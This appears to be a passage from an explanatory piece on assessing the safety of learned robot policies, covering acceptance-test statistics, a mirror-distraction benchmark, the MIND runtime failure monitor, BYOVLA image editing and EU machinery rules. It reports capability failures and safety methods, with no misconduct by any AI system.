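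A strict test also rejects many robots that meet the target. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, so its makers may want to try again. But a robot that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt and a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. The assessor should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance as well.

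The calculation assumes the runs are independent. Fifteen runs in each of 20 arrangements make 300 runs, but if the outcome depends only on the arrangement, they amount to 20 tests and the limit is 13.9% again. Mixing nuisances also weakens the claim. If the assessor divides 300 clean runs equally among ten nuisances, the overall failure rate for that mixture is below 1%, but the rate for any one nuisance could be as high as 9.5%.

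Recording the gripper's movement, as in the earlier closed-loop tests, shows how much margin is left. Suppose a repaired policy gives the cup a weight of 0.94 and the bowl 0.06. Moving the bowl 10 cm shifts the gripper 0.6 cm, within the 1 cm tolerance, so every run succeeds. But if the shift stays proportional, the gripper will miss by more than 1 cm once the bowl is 17 cm from its usual place.

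The measurements also help decide which nuisances to test first. Testing ten nuisances separately to the 1% standard takes 2,990 runs, or about 50 hours at a minute each, so it makes sense to start with the inputs that change the robot's action most.

### One cue put to the test

An assessor could easily leave mirrors off the list of nuisances. A mirror shows a second cup where there is nothing to grasp, and the reflection moves whenever the real cup does. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark for this cue called RoboDojo-Mirror.

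The study uses eight simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding clothes. The team ran each policy from the same starting scenes with no mirror, one upright mirror at the edge of the table, two at right angles, and a mirrored tabletop. Four pretrained robot policies made 120 runs in each condition. The fifth policy, GPT-6 Astra, which controls the robot by calling motion tools, made 40.

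| Policy | No mirror | One upright mirror | Two upright mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% |

Every policy did worse with every kind of mirror. But an upright mirror is also an obstacle, and the robots often hit it, so the team repeated the upright-mirror tests for two of the policies, using matte panels of the same shape in the same places. They report how many runs failed only with the mirror and how many failed only with the panel, and the success rates with panels follow from those counts.

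| Policy and set-up | Nothing added | Matte panels | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| WALL-OSS, two | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5, one | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
| Awomo-0.5, two | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

With one upright mirror, most of the loss has nothing to do with reflections. WALL-OSS loses 46 points with the mirror and 42 with a matte panel, while Awomo-0.5 loses 45 and 38, and these differences are small enough to be chance. With two mirrors, the reflections clearly matter, since they make WALL-OSS lose another 19 points and Awomo-0.5 another 33. Liu and colleagues conclude that collisions alone can't explain the results, noting that 50% to 88% of the failures specific to mirrors involved no contact with either surface. This is right, but it describes only the failures that the panels didn't also cause.

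The panels don't perfectly isolate the effect of the obstruction either, because a pale panel also looks unfamiliar. In a simulator, an assessor could separate the two effects by showing the mirror but letting the arm pass through it.

The mirrored tabletop is better evidence about reflections because it adds no obstacle, although it also changes how the table looks. In a closer study of three grasping tasks, VPP2's success fell from 97.8% to 4.4% on the mirrored tabletop. It closed its gripper on nothing and lifted in 95.6% of runs, up from zero. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 77.5% of 40 trials without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop.

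Astra's result with one mirror shows why an acceptance test needs enough runs. Its success rate fell from 65.0% to 62.5%, a difference of one success in 40 runs. Astra would seem to pass a test that allowed a loss of 5 points, but detecting a loss of that size takes hundreds of paired runs. Even without a mirror, all five policies failed more than a quarter of the time, so none was close to a 1% failure rate.

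### Raising an alarm while the robot works

ISS is too slow to monitor a moving robot. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) instead presents MIND, a method that monitors the activity the policy already produces as it runs.

1. Record the activity x of a middle layer for each token while the policy runs.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds x as a constant plus a weighted sum of learned directions, called features. Training minimises the squared error of the copy plus λ times the sum of the weights. The second term pushes most weights to zero. In one OpenVLA model, about 50 of the 16,384 features are active for any one token.
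3. Link features to events. The researchers list events in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper about to close", and the simulator marks when each is true. A feature gets an event's name if the event is true at least 90% of the times the feature fires, and if the feature fires in at least 5% of the cases where the event is true. The name must also hold on new recordings.
4. For features linked to movements, hold the feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value and check whether the arm moves as the name predicts.
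5. At every step, describe each named feature by five numbers: whether it is active, how much of the time it has been active over three windows of different lengths, and how often it has been switching on and off.
6. Train a classifier on these numbers to distinguish successful runs from the later parts of failed ones. Raise an alarm when its score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

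For example, if the feature for "gripper about to close" is active but the one for "gripper near bowl" never was, MIND would report that the policy decided to close too early. An observer would see only the gripper closing short of the bowl.

The fourth step turned out to be necessary because a feature can reliably predict a movement and still cause the opposite one. In OpenVLA, holding one feature made the arm perform the named movement in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 movements, up from 25% or less. In π0.5, the feature named for one direction made the arm move the opposite way. Ordinary probes trained with labels also pointed the wrong way.

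In simulation, MIND caught 99% of 77 failures by π0.5 and raised false alarms in 3% of 88 successful runs. A monitor that used the layer's full activity caught 95% of the failures and raised false alarms in 6% of the successful runs. With so few successful runs, MIND's true false-alarm rate could be almost 10%. Even at 3%, if a robot fails in 2% of attempts, only about 40% of alarms would be correct.

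The alarms came a median of 10 steps after the failure began for π0.5, and 17 to 28 steps after for OpenVLA. Here, a failure begins when the robot drops the object for the last time or falls behind the schedule that 90% of successful runs keep. At 20 steps a second, 10 steps is half a second, which may be soon enough to stop a robot from knocking over a shelf but is too late if the failure is the robot hitting someone's hand. The alarms were still much earlier than a timer, which for π0.5 went off 158 steps after the failure began.

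The results on a real robot are weaker. The robot had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and it failed in 11 of 19 attempts. The best of several monitors caught 8 of the 11 failures and raised one false alarm in the 8 successes. It typically caught a failure two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The researchers had fixed the designs of these monitors in advance, but picking the best one afterwards overstates performance. The main monitor had an AUC of 0.70, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.95, which includes chance (0.5). Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the operator, who stopped failing attempts so early that the monitors had little to learn from.

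MIND is also much better at detecting failures than at explaining them. A language model turns each alarm into a short note, but the failure type in the note was correct for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and 3 of 8 on the stove. A linear score divides exactly into a contribution from each event, but this doesn't apply to the π0.5 monitor that caught 99% of failures, because it was based on decision trees.

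MIND doesn't measure reliance. If a policy heads for the bowl, MIND can detect that "cup grasped" never became active, but it doesn't identify the bowl as the cause. An assessor who already knows about the fault could add "gripper near the bowl" to the list of events, which might trigger the alarm earlier.

### Editing the picture before the policy sees it

An earlier method, BYOVLA ("bring your own VLA"), does measure reliance on a working robot and acts on the result (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024, *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*). A vision-language model lists the items in the first image that are irrelevant to the task, and a segmentation model outlines each one. BYOVLA then blurs one object at a time and measures how far the policy's planned movement shifts. If the shift is 2 mm or more, it paints the object out of the image.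 For backgrounds, it adds noise instead of blurring, and changes the colour if the shift is 1 mm or more.

The researchers tested BYOVLA on a real arm in a toy kitchen. Distracting objects cut the success rate of Octo, a small VLA, by 40 points from its usual 67%, and BYOVLA restored it. On another task, OpenVLA fell from 100% to 60%, and BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 points. Painting out everything irrelevant, whether or not the policy responded to it, failed to restore Octo's performance, probably because Octo was trained on cluttered scenes and the emptied scene was too different from them. The same approach helped OpenVLA about as much as BYOVLA did.

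Measuring and editing took about two seconds, while Octo can choose actions 13 times a second. Hancock and colleagues therefore mostly chose what to edit only once, at the start of a run, which was enough because nothing else in the scene moved. The vision-language model also often missed some distractors, such as lids on the stove.

For safety, painting out an object that matters is a worse mistake than leaving in an irrelevant one. A bowl is irrelevant until somebody pushes it into the arm's path, and the policy can't avoid the bowl if the software has painted it out. Any robot that uses this method also needs a separate way to detect obstacles from the unedited images.

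DTP (Zhang et al., 2026), a later approach, uses attention maps to find and remove distracting image tokens. It needs the same precaution and has the same weaknesses as attention maps.

### Why a low score is not a guarantee

A low Nuisance Mass Ratio is encouraging because it correlates with success, but a policy with a low ratio can still be dangerous. The most obvious reason is that the score covers only the scenes where it was measured. A policy that ignores every wall and distractor in a kitchen without mirrors may still reach for a reflection in a kitchen with a mirror.

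The region labels can also be wrong. On a real robot they usually come from a segmentation model, and its errors affect the score. In the earlier example, 31 of the 77 most important tokens lay on nuisance regions, a ratio of 0.40. If 10 of those tokens lie on the cup's reflection and the segmentation model labels it as a cup, the score wrongly counts them as reliance on the cup, and the ratio falls to 0.27 even though the policy hasn't changed.

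Finally, a policy can use the right evidence and still act badly. In one of the mirror experiments, a panel hid the cups from the main camera. Astra found and touched the real cups in all 15 runs but completed the task in only two. Similarly, a robot may locate a person's hand perfectly and still move too fast to stop in time.

Zhang and colleagues warn against treating ISS or the ratio as a formal guarantee. They write that the scores "do not certify the correctness of a model's reasoning", and recommend using them alongside other tests, uncertainty estimates and human judgement.

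### What the European rules require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess and reduce a machine's risks. They must define its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, and estimate how severe and how likely injuries are. Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.

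If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operates with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must keep it within a defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

None of these provisions mentions saliency maps or which inputs a policy relies on. A reliance measurement could still support the risk assessment by helping to identify hazards and the conditions in which they arise. A safety case for an industrial robot would also have to address ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for such robots.

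The regulation has stricter rules for machine-learning systems that have self-evolving behaviour and ensure a safety function, meaning one that serves a protective measure. According to a European Parliament summary, a third party must assess these systems. The rules probably wouldn't cover a policy that only picks up cups, but they might cover a learned monitor that stops the arm before it hits someone. The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so manufacturers will need legal advice on whether the term covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

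The regulation also sets an order for reducing risks, which shows where a diagnosis can be useful. The manufacturer must first eliminate the hazard or minimise it through design, then add protective measures, and then inform users of any remaining risks. For a policy that still follows the bowl slightly, the first step might be a tray that holds the cup and bowl in place, the second a limit on the gripper's force, and the third an instruction to keep other bowls away.

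The written case should claim no more than the tests support. For the bowl, it might state that this version of the policy had no failures in 299 different arrangements with the bowl up to 10 cm from its usual place. Its failure rate in such scenes is therefore below 1% at 95% confidence. The case should add that moving the bowl 10 cm shifted the gripper by 0.6 cm, and that nobody tested the robot near a mirror.
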